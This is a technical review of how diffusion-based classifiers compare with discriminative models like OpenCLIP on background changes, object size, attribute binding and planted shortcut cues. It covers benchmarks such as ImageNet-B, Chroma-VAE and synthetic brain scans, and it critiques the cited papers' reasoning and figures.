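On Waterbirds, the diffusion classifier that Li and colleagues trained from scratch handled mismatched backgrounds far better than their discriminative networks. But Fathi and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2, a pretrained model, lost more accuracy than OpenCLIP, a discriminative model, when the background of a photograph changed.

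OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 was chosen for the comparison because Stable Diffusion 2 uses the same text encoder, the part that turns a prompt into numbers. OpenCLIP matches the encoded prompt directly to the picture, while Stable Diffusion uses it to predict noise at 50 evenly spaced noise levels. The text encoder therefore can't explain a difference in accuracy, but the training pictures, the image network or the training objective can.

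### Repainting the background

The test pictures come from ImageNet-B, which Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024) introduced in *ObjectCompose*. They started with 30,000 ImageNet pictures that a group of seven discriminative networks classified correctly. They removed those without a clear boundary between object and background, such as a mountain tent with a mountain behind it. They then used a segmentation model to outline the objects and kept the 5,505 pictures with the most accurate outlines, which came from 582 classes.

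A version of Stable Diffusion 2 made for filling in parts of pictures then repainted everything outside the outline. The prompt was one of four kinds:

- **Class name:** the name of the object in the picture.
- **Caption:** a description of the original picture, written by the captioning model BLIP-2.
- **Colour:** for example, a vivid red background.
- **Texture:** for example, distorted textures in the background.

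Fathi and colleagues used the 20 classes with the best image quality, which gave them 525 pictures per condition. They also made a version with the background removed. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the change from the original pictures in brackets.

| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 91.43 | 97.52 |
| Class name | 96.95 (+5.5) | 99.62 (+2.1) |
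| Caption | 84.95 (−6.5) | 94.48 (−3.0) |
| Colour | 76.76 (−14.7) | 92.00 (−5.5) |
| Texture | 72.38 (−19.1) | 90.10 (−7.4) |
| None | 81.30 (−10.1) | 97.14 (−0.4) |

Fathi and colleagues write that OpenCLIP fell by only about 2 points, but their own figures give 5.5 for colour and 7.4 for texture.

Both models did better when the background suited the label, so both probably use the background to some extent. Part of this gain may come from how the pictures were made. Malik and colleagues saw a similar gain of 3.8 points for seven CLIP models but a loss of 2.4 points for networks trained on ImageNet. They suggest that the CLIP models benefited because a CLIP text encoder had guided the repainting.

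### Comparing models of similar accuracy

OpenCLIP made fewer errors than the diffusion classifier on the original backgrounds (13 against 45), which complicates the comparison. On textured backgrounds, OpenCLIP's errors rose to 52 and the diffusion classifier's to 145. The diffusion classifier's accuracy fell by far more percentage points, but its errors roughly tripled while OpenCLIP's quadrupled. OpenCLIP held up clearly better on both measures only on pictures without a background, where its errors rose to 15 and the diffusion classifier's to 98.

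Effective robustness would account for this, but measuring it requires testing many discriminative models. Fathi and colleagues tested only one, while Malik and colleagues tested many on the full ImageNet-B. EVA-CLIP, in the table, is a later family of CLIP models.

| Classifier | Classes | Original | Texture | Fall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 20 | 91.4 | 72.4 | 19.1 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 20 | 97.5 | 90.1 | 7.4 |
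| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 582 | 88.6 | 69.1 | 19.5 |
| EVA-CLIP B/16 | 582 | 90.2 | 74.4 | 15.8 |
| EVA-CLIP g/14 | 582 | 90.8 | 75.9 | 14.9 |
| EVA-CLIP E/14+ | 582 | 95.8 | 88.4 | 7.4 |
| Seven ImageNet-trained networks, average | 582 | 98.3 | 80.2 | 18.0 |

Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell by a similar amount to that of several discriminative models. The comparison probably favors Stable Diffusion, because Malik and colleagues' models had to distinguish more classes and were tested on the hardest of four texture prompts. Still, a 19-point loss isn't unique to generative classifiers, and neither is the loss from removing the background. When Malik and colleagues masked the backgrounds of 1,000 original pictures, the average accuracy of the ImageNet-trained networks fell from 97.7% to 84.4%, a larger drop than Stable Diffusion's.

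Relying on shape doesn't protect a classifier from a changed background. In the same data, the average accuracy of two networks that had learned to rely on shape from Stylized-ImageNet fell from 89.2% to 59.5% when the background became textured. Stable Diffusion's high shape bias is therefore compatible with its losses on ImageNet-B.

Because there are only 20 classes, a few with unusually important backgrounds could also affect the result. Even the original photographs may resemble Stable Diffusion's training data less than they resemble OpenCLIP's. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues calculated that only 3.4% of ImageNet's test pictures would pass the filters used to select Stable Diffusion 2's training data, mainly because most are too low in resolution.

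### Changing a large object or a small one

Fathi and colleagues' second test uses pictures of two to five objects, one noticeably larger than the rest. The classifier chooses between a correct prompt and one with a single wrong object. Suppose a picture shows a large fork, a cup and a key. In the easier condition, the correct prompt names the fork first and the wrong prompt replaces the fork. In the harder condition, the correct prompt names the fork last and the wrong prompt replaces the cup or the key.

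The diffusion classifier's accuracy was 95.3% in the easier condition and 58.5% in the harder one, a gap of about 37 percentage points. OpenCLIP scored 99.7% and 76.8%, a gap of about 23 points. Guessing would give 50%, so the diffusion classifier was only slightly better than chance at detecting when a small object was wrong.

Fathi and colleagues blame the summing of errors over all pixels, which lets a large object hide a mismatch in a small one. They think the scoring rule makes this unavoidable.

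But both prompts in the harder condition name the fork, so much of the error on the fork should be the same under both and cancel out. A simpler explanation is that replacing a small object changes the error on fewer pixels. If the change of prompt also slightly alters the noise predictions on the large object, that random variation could outweigh the small object's contribution when there are few noise samples. Repeating the test with more samples would distinguish these explanations, because random variation would average out and a systematic preference for large objects would remain.

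The two conditions also differ in word order. Fathi and colleagues attribute the gap to object size because the share of error on the largest object hardly depended on whether the prompt named it first or last. A more direct test would name the largest object first in both conditions and vary only which object the wrong prompt replaces.

### Matching attributes to objects

On their third test, Fathi and colleagues report that the diffusion classifier was less biased than OpenCLIP. Each picture shows two objects, such as an orange carrot and a purple eggplant, and the classifier has to choose a prompt that gives the carrot's colour. A common mistake is to pick the other object's colour and answer "a purple carrot and another object". The measure, called concept association bias (CAB), is

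CAB = (share of answers with the other object's attribute − share of correct answers + 1) / 2

It is 1 if the model always picks the other object's attribute and 0 if it is always right. The table gives both shares as percentages.

| Attribute | OpenCLIP correct | OpenCLIP other object's | OpenCLIP CAB | Diffusion correct | Diffusion other object's | Diffusion CAB |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
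| Natural colour | 11.2 | 86.7 | 0.88 | 21.2 | 64.0 | 0.71 |
| Unnatural colour | 61.9 | 36.1 | 0.37 | 61.5 | 33.9 | 0.36 |
| Part | 9.5 | 60.2 | 0.75 | 11.2 | 16.0 | 0.52 |
| Material | 25.9 | 44.5 | 0.59 | 7.9 | 15.6 | 0.54 |
| Shape | 38.2 | 61.9 | 0.62 | 55.4 | 44.6 | 0.45 |
| Size | 33.8 | 66.2 | 0.66 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 0.47 |
| Temperature | 25.8 | 74.2 | 0.74 | 48.7 | 51.3 | 0.51 |

The diffusion classifier has the lower CAB in every row, but this is weaker evidence of better understanding than it seems. In the last three rows the two shares add up to about 100%, which suggests that the models chose between only two answers. If so, guessing would give a CAB of 0.5, and the diffusion classifier's scores are close to that.

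For parts and materials, about three quarters of Stable Diffusion's answers named neither object's attribute, which also brings CAB towards 0.5. Fathi and colleagues write that Stable Diffusion had higher two-object accuracy in every category, but it scored lower than OpenCLIP on material and slightly lower on unnatural colours. Its clearest advantage was on natural colours, where it was right nearly twice as often as OpenCLIP, though still only 21% of the time.

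### High error in the background

To explain the background results, Fathi and colleagues mapped where the reconstruction errors occur. They added noise to a picture, removed it in a single step under a given prompt and compared the result with the original pixel by pixel. Most of the error lay in the background. The ratio of object error to background error was 0.40 to 0.50 for the original, class-name and caption backgrounds, and 0.25 to 0.35 for colour and texture backgrounds. They conclude that the background dominates the classifier's decision.

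That doesn't follow, because the classifier's choice depends only on how the error differs between prompts. If e(wrong) and e(right) are the errors on a pixel under two labels, the classifier picks the right one when

Σ over the object [e(wrong) − e(right)] + Σ over the background [e(wrong) − e(right)] > 0

A background that is equally hard to predict under both labels adds nothing to this sum, even if its error is large. The table shows two invented pictures.

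| Picture and label | Object error | Background error | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First picture, right label | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| First picture, wrong label | 46 | 100 | 146 |
| Second picture, right label | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Second picture, wrong label | 46 | 92 | 138 |

The classifier gets the first picture right because of the object and the second wrong because of the background. Under the correct label, the ratio of object error to background error is 0.40 for both pictures, so this ratio doesn't show whether the object or the background decided the classification.

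A ratio below 1 may also arise only because the object covers less area than the background. If an object fills 30% of a picture and the error is spread evenly, the ratio of total object error to total background error is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Detailed textures are hard to predict under any label, which could explain why the ratio drops further when the background is textured.

A map of the differences would be more informative. *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition* (2023) shows how to split the information a prompt gives about a picture into one term per pixel, calculated from squared errors. Subtracting one label's terms from another's, then summing over the object and the background separately, would show which region determined each answer.

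Scoring only the object's pixels would also test this explanation. If accuracy on textured backgrounds recovered, the problem would be adding up the errors over the whole image. If accuracy stayed low, reweighting the pixels would not help, because the background would be affecting the noise predictions on the object itself. The network uses the whole image to make those predictions.

The choice of noise may also matter. *Noise Matters* argues that useful noise should damage the regions that distinguish the classes, which are mostly in the foreground. Its method learns one noise pattern for a dataset and trains a small network to adjust it for each picture. With two labelled examples per class, this did better on average than the usual method with five random noise samples. The paper doesn't test changed backgrounds, but the gain shows that one diffusion model can give quite different answers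 under different scoring rules. Fathi and colleagues tested only one scoring rule.

### How little the label adds to the likelihood

An older argument explains why a generative model might predict the background badly in ways that depend on the label. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, split the loss for a picture x and its label y into two parts:

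−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x)

For a model that ignores the label and treats all C labels as equally likely, the second part of the loss is log C, or 3.3 bits with ten labels. Their model of CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide, needed about 3.5 bits for each of the 3,072 colour values in a picture, or more than 10,000 bits in all. Learning to classify perfectly would therefore lower the loss by about 0.03%.

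Their experiments fit this argument, since the model that described the pictures better was much worse at classifying them. A model trained only to assign high probability to the pictures classified 56.8% of CIFAR-10 correctly. Adding a classification loss raised accuracy to 83.2%, but it also raised the number of bits needed to describe the pictures from 3.47 to 3.54 per value. Over a whole picture, the extra 0.07 bits per value add up to about 215 bits, some 65 times the information in the label.

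Small mistakes in modelling a large background could therefore outweigh the evidence from the object, but only if they differ between labels. The argument shows that training does little to prevent such mistakes, but not that they occur. Newer generative models, such as the diffusion model trained on ImageNet, also classify far better than older ones, even though they are trained without a classification loss.

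Fetaya and colleagues also put handwritten digits on backgrounds taken from CIFAR-10. This made the images much harder to model, at 4.58 bits per value instead of 1.10, but accuracy only fell from 99% to 98%. A generative model can apparently still classify images with complicated backgrounds, at least when training includes a classification loss. The backgrounds were random, so the model had no shortcut to learn from them.

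### Stable Diffusion 3 and the choice of noise levels

Fathi and colleagues repeated parts of their tests on Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a transformer and a different training objective. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for CAB.

| Test | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| CAB, natural colour | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Large object changed | 95.3 | 75.6 |
| Small object changed | 58.5 | 48.2 |
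| Original background | 91.4 | 42.1 |
| Textured background | 72.4 | 26.7 |

The paper concludes that Stable Diffusion and OpenCLIP have the same biases. Their accuracy fell in the same places, but it is hard to determine why a classifier fails on altered photographs when it gets only 42% of clear ones right. When a small object was wrong, that classifier did no better than guessing.

In *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025) suggest a reason for the weak results. They had three versions of Stable Diffusion generate pictures from the same prompts, then tested each version on its own pictures and on the others'. All three did best on their own. The medium-sized Stable Diffusion 3 lost the most on other models' pictures, up to 40 points on some tasks. On pictures from Stable Diffusion 2, its accuracy was zero at more than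 half of the noise levels.

This matters for ImageNet-B because a version of Stable Diffusion 2 painted the new backgrounds. Stable Diffusion 3 may have done worse on the repainted pictures because it handles that model's output badly, regardless of what it learned about backgrounds. The same effect should have made the pictures easier for Stable Diffusion 2, so it can't explain why Stable Diffusion 2 also did worse.

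Jeong and colleagues also learned a weight for each noise level, training on 5% of a dataset and checking the result on another 5%. The learned weights raised Stable Diffusion 3's accuracy from 63% to 98% on a test of matching attributes to objects. When they had the model restore a noisy picture with a correct or incorrect prompt, it followed the prompt without generating a new picture only at intermediate noise levels.

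Reweighting hardly helped Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2, which suggests that uniform weights already work well for them. Fathi and colleagues' main results are therefore less open to this objection than their replication. A fair replication would require choosing weights for Stable Diffusion 3 on unaltered photographs, then testing it on photographs with changed backgrounds.

### Rare pictures and conflicting ones

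A classifier can also fail on a changed background because the whole picture is unusual. Kim, Wi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization*, found that diffusion classifiers do worse on rare pictures. They selected 1,000 rare and 1,000 common pictures from CIFAR-10, measuring rarity by how close each picture's nearest neighbours were. Stable Diffusion 1.5 classified 73.1% of the rare pictures correctly and 79.2% of the common ones. Rarity within CIFAR-10 may differ from rarity in the model's training data.

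Their remedy, MiPO, fine-tunes the model on pictures it generates itself:

1. For each caption, the model generates a group of pictures from the same starting noise.
2. The program adds heavy noise to each picture, and the original model estimates the clean picture in one step. The rarity score is the distance between this estimate and the picture.
3. Training makes the model more likely to generate the pictures with above-average scores in their group. A penalty keeps it close to the original model.

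The method needs captions but no real images or labels. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after fine-tuning. CIFAR-10-C contains corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 images.

| Test set | SD 1.5 before | SD 1.5 after | SD 2 before | SD 2 after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.4 | 87.9 | 88.6 | 87.0 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 57.7 | 59.8 | 64.6 | 65.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 46.5 | 47.3 | 51.5 | 55.3 |
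| Caltech | 97.8 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| SUN09 | 64.7 | 68.3 | 64.7 | 69.3 |

Kim and colleagues report gains of up to 3.8 points, which is Stable Diffusion 2's gain on Tiny ImageNet, but the same model gained 4.5 points on SUN09. Accuracy fell on LabelMe and VOC2007, where many pictures show several objects. Stable Diffusion 1.5 lost 7.6 points on LabelMe and 5.0 on VOC2007. In the CIFAR-10 test, fine-tuning raised accuracy to 81.7% on rare pictures and 82.5% on common ones, which nearly closed the gap between them.

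Kim and colleagues use "minority" for pictures that are rare, meaning that their overall probability, p(x), is low, whereas shortcut research uses it for pictures with a cue that points to a different label. A photo of a cow from directly below is rare, but nothing about the angle suggests another animal. A cow on a beach may conflict with the grass shortcut, though a large enough collection could contain thousands of similar pictures. The rarity score doesn't measure this conflict, and it may also be high for a picture that is simply very detailed.

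The colour and texture backgrounds in ImageNet-B, such as vivid red or distorted ones, are unusual behind almost any object, but they seldom suggest another label the way water behind a landbird does. Stable Diffusion's losses could therefore come from the lack of a helpful background, difficulty with strange pictures, or both. To test for a background shortcut, researchers could place each object on a background typical of another class and count how often the classifier chooses that class. For example, it might label a goldfish in a desert as a camel.

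## Known shortcuts in small datasets: Chroma-VAE and synthetic brain scans

An experimenter who adds a cue to a dataset can choose which label it appears with and how often, then calculate how much even a perfect classifier would rely on it.

In *Chroma-VAE*, Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) added patches and colours to small images as shortcuts and found that generative models did not avoid them by themselves. They use a generative model to isolate the shortcut, then discard the part of the latent code that holds it. In *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2023) added small deformations to synthetic brain scans.

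### Splitting the code in two

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses a picture x into a short list of numbers z, called the latent code, and a decoder that rebuilds the picture from the code. For each picture, the encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, and the decoder uses a code drawn at random from it. Training maximizes the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The ELBO is higher when the reconstruction is accurate and lower when the distribution of codes differs from a standard Gaussian.

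Chroma-VAE divides the code into two parts, z₁ and z₂, and trains in two stages:

1. The encoder, the decoder and a label classifier learn together. The decoder uses the whole code, but the classifier sees only z₁.
2. The researchers discard that classifier, freeze the encoder and train a new classifier on z₂ alone.

The loss in the first stage, summed over the training examples, is

L = −Σ [ELBO(x) + λ × log p(y|z₁)]

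The constant λ gives the label more weight, because its share of the loss is otherwise tiny compared with that of the pixels.

The label affects the encoder only through z₁, so z₁ tends to store whatever predicts the label most compactly, which is often the shortcut. The decoder can then get the shortcut from z₁, so storing it again in z₂ would lower the ELBO without improving the reconstruction.

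To check that networks do store shortcuts first, the team added a 10 × 10 pixel blue square to 90% of the pictures of blond people in CelebA and trained a discriminative network to recognize blond hair. They then trained a decoder on the network's hidden layer. The decoder reproduced the square sharply, but the faces with the square all looked much the same. Heatmaps showed that networks with smaller hidden layers concentrated more on the square.

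### A patch that gives the answer away

The team tested several classifiers on this task with the patch on all the blond people, on nobody, or on everyone who wasn't blond. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Classifier | Patch on blond people | No patch | Patch on everyone else |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Discriminative, ERM | 99.8 | 90.9 | 4.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 99.6 | 92.8 | 6.5 |
| VAE and classifier trained together | 99.7 | 89.5 | 4.7 |
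| VAE first, classifier afterwards | 99.6 | 91.5 | 9.9 |
| Class-conditional generative classifier | 93.5 | 61.2 | 4.0 |
| Chroma-VAE, classifier on z₂ | 95.6 | 91.8 | 87.2 |

Of the three models, only the class-conditional one classifies with p(x|y) and Bayes' rule. The two plain VAE classifiers model p(x) and p(y|x), much like the text classifiers that put the label last. All three failed when the patch moved, so modelling the whole image is not enough to avoid a shortcut.

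But a perfect generative classifier would also fail this test. In training, the patch never appears on anyone who isn't blond, so its likelihood under the non-blond label is zero, and a classifier using Bayes' rule would label every patched person blond, whatever their hair color. A missing patch is ten-to-one evidence against blond hair. The result is therefore weak evidence about datasets such as Waterbirds, where both classes include exceptions to the shortcut. The class-conditional model also described faces poorly, since it got only 61.2% right without any patches.

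Chroma-VAE does better than a perfect model of the training data would because it discards information. With the patch reversed, its accuracy was still about five percentage points below the 92.1% achieved by a reference classifier that ignores the patch. Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues infer that z₁ had also captured some useful features.

Chroma-VAE checked the split by keeping one part of the code and filling the other with random numbers. With z₁ kept, the decoder drew many different faces, all with the patch. With z₂ kept, it drew faces much like the original, but only some had the patch.

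### Coloured digits

ColoredMNIST is a set of handwritten digits in red or green. The task is to separate 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that identifies every digit correctly matches the label 75% of the time. In training, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time. The test set reverses this relationship.

| Classifier | Same colours as training | Reversed colours |
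|---|---:|---:|
| Discriminative, ERM | 87.8 | 17.8 |
| VAE and classifier trained together | 89.0 | 13.2 |
| VAE first, classifier afterwards | 89.7 | 11.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| Discriminative, black-and-white images | 60.8 | 65.6 |
| Chroma-VAE, classifier on z₂ | 72.5 | 72.4 |

Here too, the exact rule uses the shortcut. Colour shifts the log-odds by log 9, or 2.2, and the digit by only log 3, or 1.1, so the best in-distribution classifier always follows colour. It scores 90% in distribution and 10% when the colour correlation is reversed. The classifiers with a VAE came closer to those figures than the discriminative one did, because modelling the training data better made them rely slightly more on colour.

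Chroma-VAE came within three points of the 75% limit, but the split may not be the only reason. Its final classifier takes a vote among the most similar training examples, which averages out wrong labels. The network trained on black-and-white images had no colour to rely on and still did worse, probably because it memorized some of the wrong labels. Running the same voting classifier on black-and-white images would show how much of the gain comes from the vote.

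### Training without exceptions

In their larger tests on faces and "dominoes", the team removed every minority example from the training set. Each domino pairs a handwritten 0 or 1 with an image of a coat or a dress, and the classifier has to identify the clothing. They also mixed 20,000 chest X-rays from NIH and CheXpert so that 90% of the NIH images were negative for pneumonia and 90% of the CheXpert images were positive. Each table cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

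| Task and shortcut | ERM | Just Train Twice | Chroma-VAE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blond hair, gender | 64.2 / 29.4 | 65.3 / 28.3 | 82.0 / 54.4 |
| "Attractive", smiling | 62.5 / 21.5 | 64.7 / 30.0 | 66.9 / 53.1 |
| Clothing, digit | 50.4 / 0.6 | 50.6 / 0.8 | 78.5 / 73.8 |
| Pneumonia, image source | 85.0 / 10.3 | 64.2 / 52.3 | 59.9 / 57.8 |

Just Train Twice relies on minority examples, which the datasets in the first three rows lack, but Chroma-VAE doesn't need them. On X-rays, however, Chroma-VAE's worst-group accuracy was less than eight points above the 50% expected by chance, and its average accuracy was 25 points lower than ERM's. The researchers attribute these results to the VAE, which did not model X-rays well enough to keep the signs of pneumonia.

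When the cue and the label always agree, the data cannot show which feature is the core one. Chroma-VAE treats the more compact feature as the shortcut. That works for a digit next to a picture of a coat, but the method would discard the core feature if it were the more compact one. Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues also point out that some shortcuts, such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds, take a lot of information to describe.

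Users must also choose how much of the code to assign to z₁. If z₁ is too large, it stores the core feature as well as the shortcut. The team suggests choosing the size by inspecting partial reconstructions, which works best when users already know what the shortcut looks like.

### Building brain scans with a known cue

A blue patch is much simpler than the cues in a medical scan. Stanley's group at the University of Calgary built a tool called Simulated Bias in Artificial Medical Images (SimBA), which makes three-dimensional brain scans with a planted cue:

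1. The program starts from a template of an average brain, about 5.7 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) in size.
2. It deforms the whole brain slightly to create a distinct simulated person. The possible deformations come from a statistical model of 50 real scans.
3. For "diseased" and "non-diseased" people, it applies different deformations to one small region, the left insular cortex.
4. It adds a further local deformation to 70% of the diseased scans and 30% of the others. This is the planted cue.

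The group simulated 2,002 people and made three versions of each scan: one without the cue, one with the cue next to the disease region, and one with the cue in the opposite hemisphere. They also matched disease severity between people with and without the cue, so that severity could not act as a second shortcut.

The researchers trained a convolutional network on each version with five random seeds. To measure reliance on the cue, they compared how often the network predicted disease in people with and without the cue, separately for diseased and healthy people. They then subtracted the small differences already present in the version without the cue.

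| Planted cue | Accuracy (%) | Gap among diseased people (points) | Gap among healthy people (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 84.8 | – | – |
| Near the disease region | 87.7 | 22.1 | 20.3 |
| Far from the disease region | 86.8 | 17.4 | 11.9 |

Accuracy rose when the scans contained the cue because the test and training scans had the same 70/30 split. Stanley and colleagues conclude that the network probably used the cue as a shortcut, though perhaps less when the cue was far from the disease region.

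### How large a gap to expect

A perfect classifier would also show a gap. The cue multiplies the odds of disease by 7/3 when it is present and by 3/7 when it is absent. Suppose the signs of disease give each scan a score with a Gaussian distribution in each class, and that the score alone is right 84.8% of the time. A classifier that weighs the score and the cue exactly as the training data justify would then predict disease this often:

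| | With the cue | Without the cue | Gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Diseased people | 92.5% | 73.1% | 19.4 |
| Healthy people | 26.9% | 7.5% | 19.4 |

Its overall accuracy would be 86.7%. These figures are rough inferences from the published accuracy, but they are close to what the network did. The network seems to have used the cue about as much as the training data justified. On test scans where the cue was split evenly between the classes, the same rule would score about 83%, slightly less than a classifier that ignored the cue.

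Another of the researchers' results supports this reading. They trained separate networks for people assigned to the cue group and for everyone else, using scans in which nobody had the cue. The networks could differ only because disease was more common in one group's training scans (70%) than in the other's (30%). The gaps were still 22.9 points for diseased people and 18.7 for healthy ones.

Reweighting the training scans nearly removed the gaps. Scans of diseased people were weighted by about 1.67 if they lacked the cue and about 0.71 if they had it, so that the cue no longer predicted the label. The gap among diseased people fell from 22.1 points to 0.4 with the near cue, and overall accuracy stayed comparable. Evidently, a discriminative classifier could learn to recognize the disease without the cue once the researchers supplied group labels.

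Unlearning, which changes the network's features until a classifier trained on them can't tell who has the cue, worked less well. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance, but a 12.2-point gap remained among diseased people with the near cue. So failing to find a cue in a network's features doesn't prove that the network's answers don't depend on it.

### Testing a generative classifier on the same scans

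Researchers began testing a diffusion classifier on synthetic brain scans in 2025. The calculation gives these tests a baseline. With a 70/30 split, a diffusion classifier that modelled the scans perfectly would also show gaps of about 19 points, so gaps of that size would not mean its training had gone wrong. A much smaller gap could mean the classifier gives more weight to the disease, or that its model of the scans misses the planted deformation.

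Researchers could use the paired scans to distinguish between these explanations. They could give one trained classifier scans of the same simulated person with and without the cue and measure how much its log-odds change. The exact shift is log(7/3) − log(3/7), or about 1.7. Adding or removing the cue changes nothing about the disease, unlike editing a pacemaker out of a real X-ray.

Researchers still use SimBA. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tests a remedy on it, as well as on X-rays and skin photographs with planted noise and squares. But *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that SimBA can simulate only local deformations and brightness artefacts, while real scans contain many cues that interact. Some of the Calgary researchers later used real scans in the Parkinson's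 experiment by Vigneshwaran and colleagues.

### Diffusion classifiers on real medical images

Most of the earlier evidence on generative classifiers for medical images came from Camelyon17. In *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty*, Favero, Saremi and colleagues (2025) tested diffusion classifiers on two other datasets. They used 20,404 chest X-rays from CheXpert, half with fluid around the lungs and half with no finding, and 10,212 skin photographs from ISIC, half showing melanoma.

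Their classifiers don't average the errors across draws; each draw counts as one vote for the class with the lower error. Suppose the errors in three draws are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.90 under "healthy" and 0.12, 0.22 and 0.80 under "diseased". The averages are 0.40 and 0.38, so averaging, the usual rule, gives "diseased", but "healthy" wins the vote two to one. Errors are larger when there is more noise, so a few very noisy draws can dominate an average. On CheXpert, voting was more accurate than averaging, especially with many draws.

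| Classifier | CheXpert accuracy (%) | ISIC accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 91.6 | 93.6 |
| Swin-B, a discriminative transformer | 86.1 | 95.9 |
| Diffusion transformer, from scratch | 86.1 | 90.4 |
| U-shaped diffusion network, from scratch | 84.5 | 91.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 2, fine-tuned | 85.0 | 94.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 2, zero-shot | 48.8 | 39.7 |

The researchers call the diffusion classifiers competitive, which is fair for the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on skin photographs. On X-rays, the diffusion models roughly matched the discriminative transformers, but the best diffusion model made about 65% more errors than ResNet-50. Classifying each image took 3.72 seconds on a data-centre graphics card. Sarker, Sarker and colleagues report that another generative classifier classified mammograms better than earlier methods.

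Favero and colleagues split each collection at random, so we can't tell from these accuracies whether the models used shortcuts. The X-ray task probably has spurious cues, because patients with fluid around their lungs are usually sicker than patients with no finding and are more likely to have tubes or a portable scan.

The team suggests that a diffusion classifier can reveal shortcuts through the images it generates. They add noise to a patient's X-ray, have the model restore it under the opposite label, and map what changed. In one example, signs of disease in both lungs faded. But they generated these images with guidance, a technique that exaggerates the differences between labels, so the maps may highlight features that matter little when the model classifies the original image.

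CheXpert also records whether each image shows a support device, such as a pacemaker or a tube. Researchers could test whether the existing classifiers use this shortcut, without any new training, by comparing their performance on patients whose device status fits the usual pattern for their label and on patients whose device status conflicts with it.
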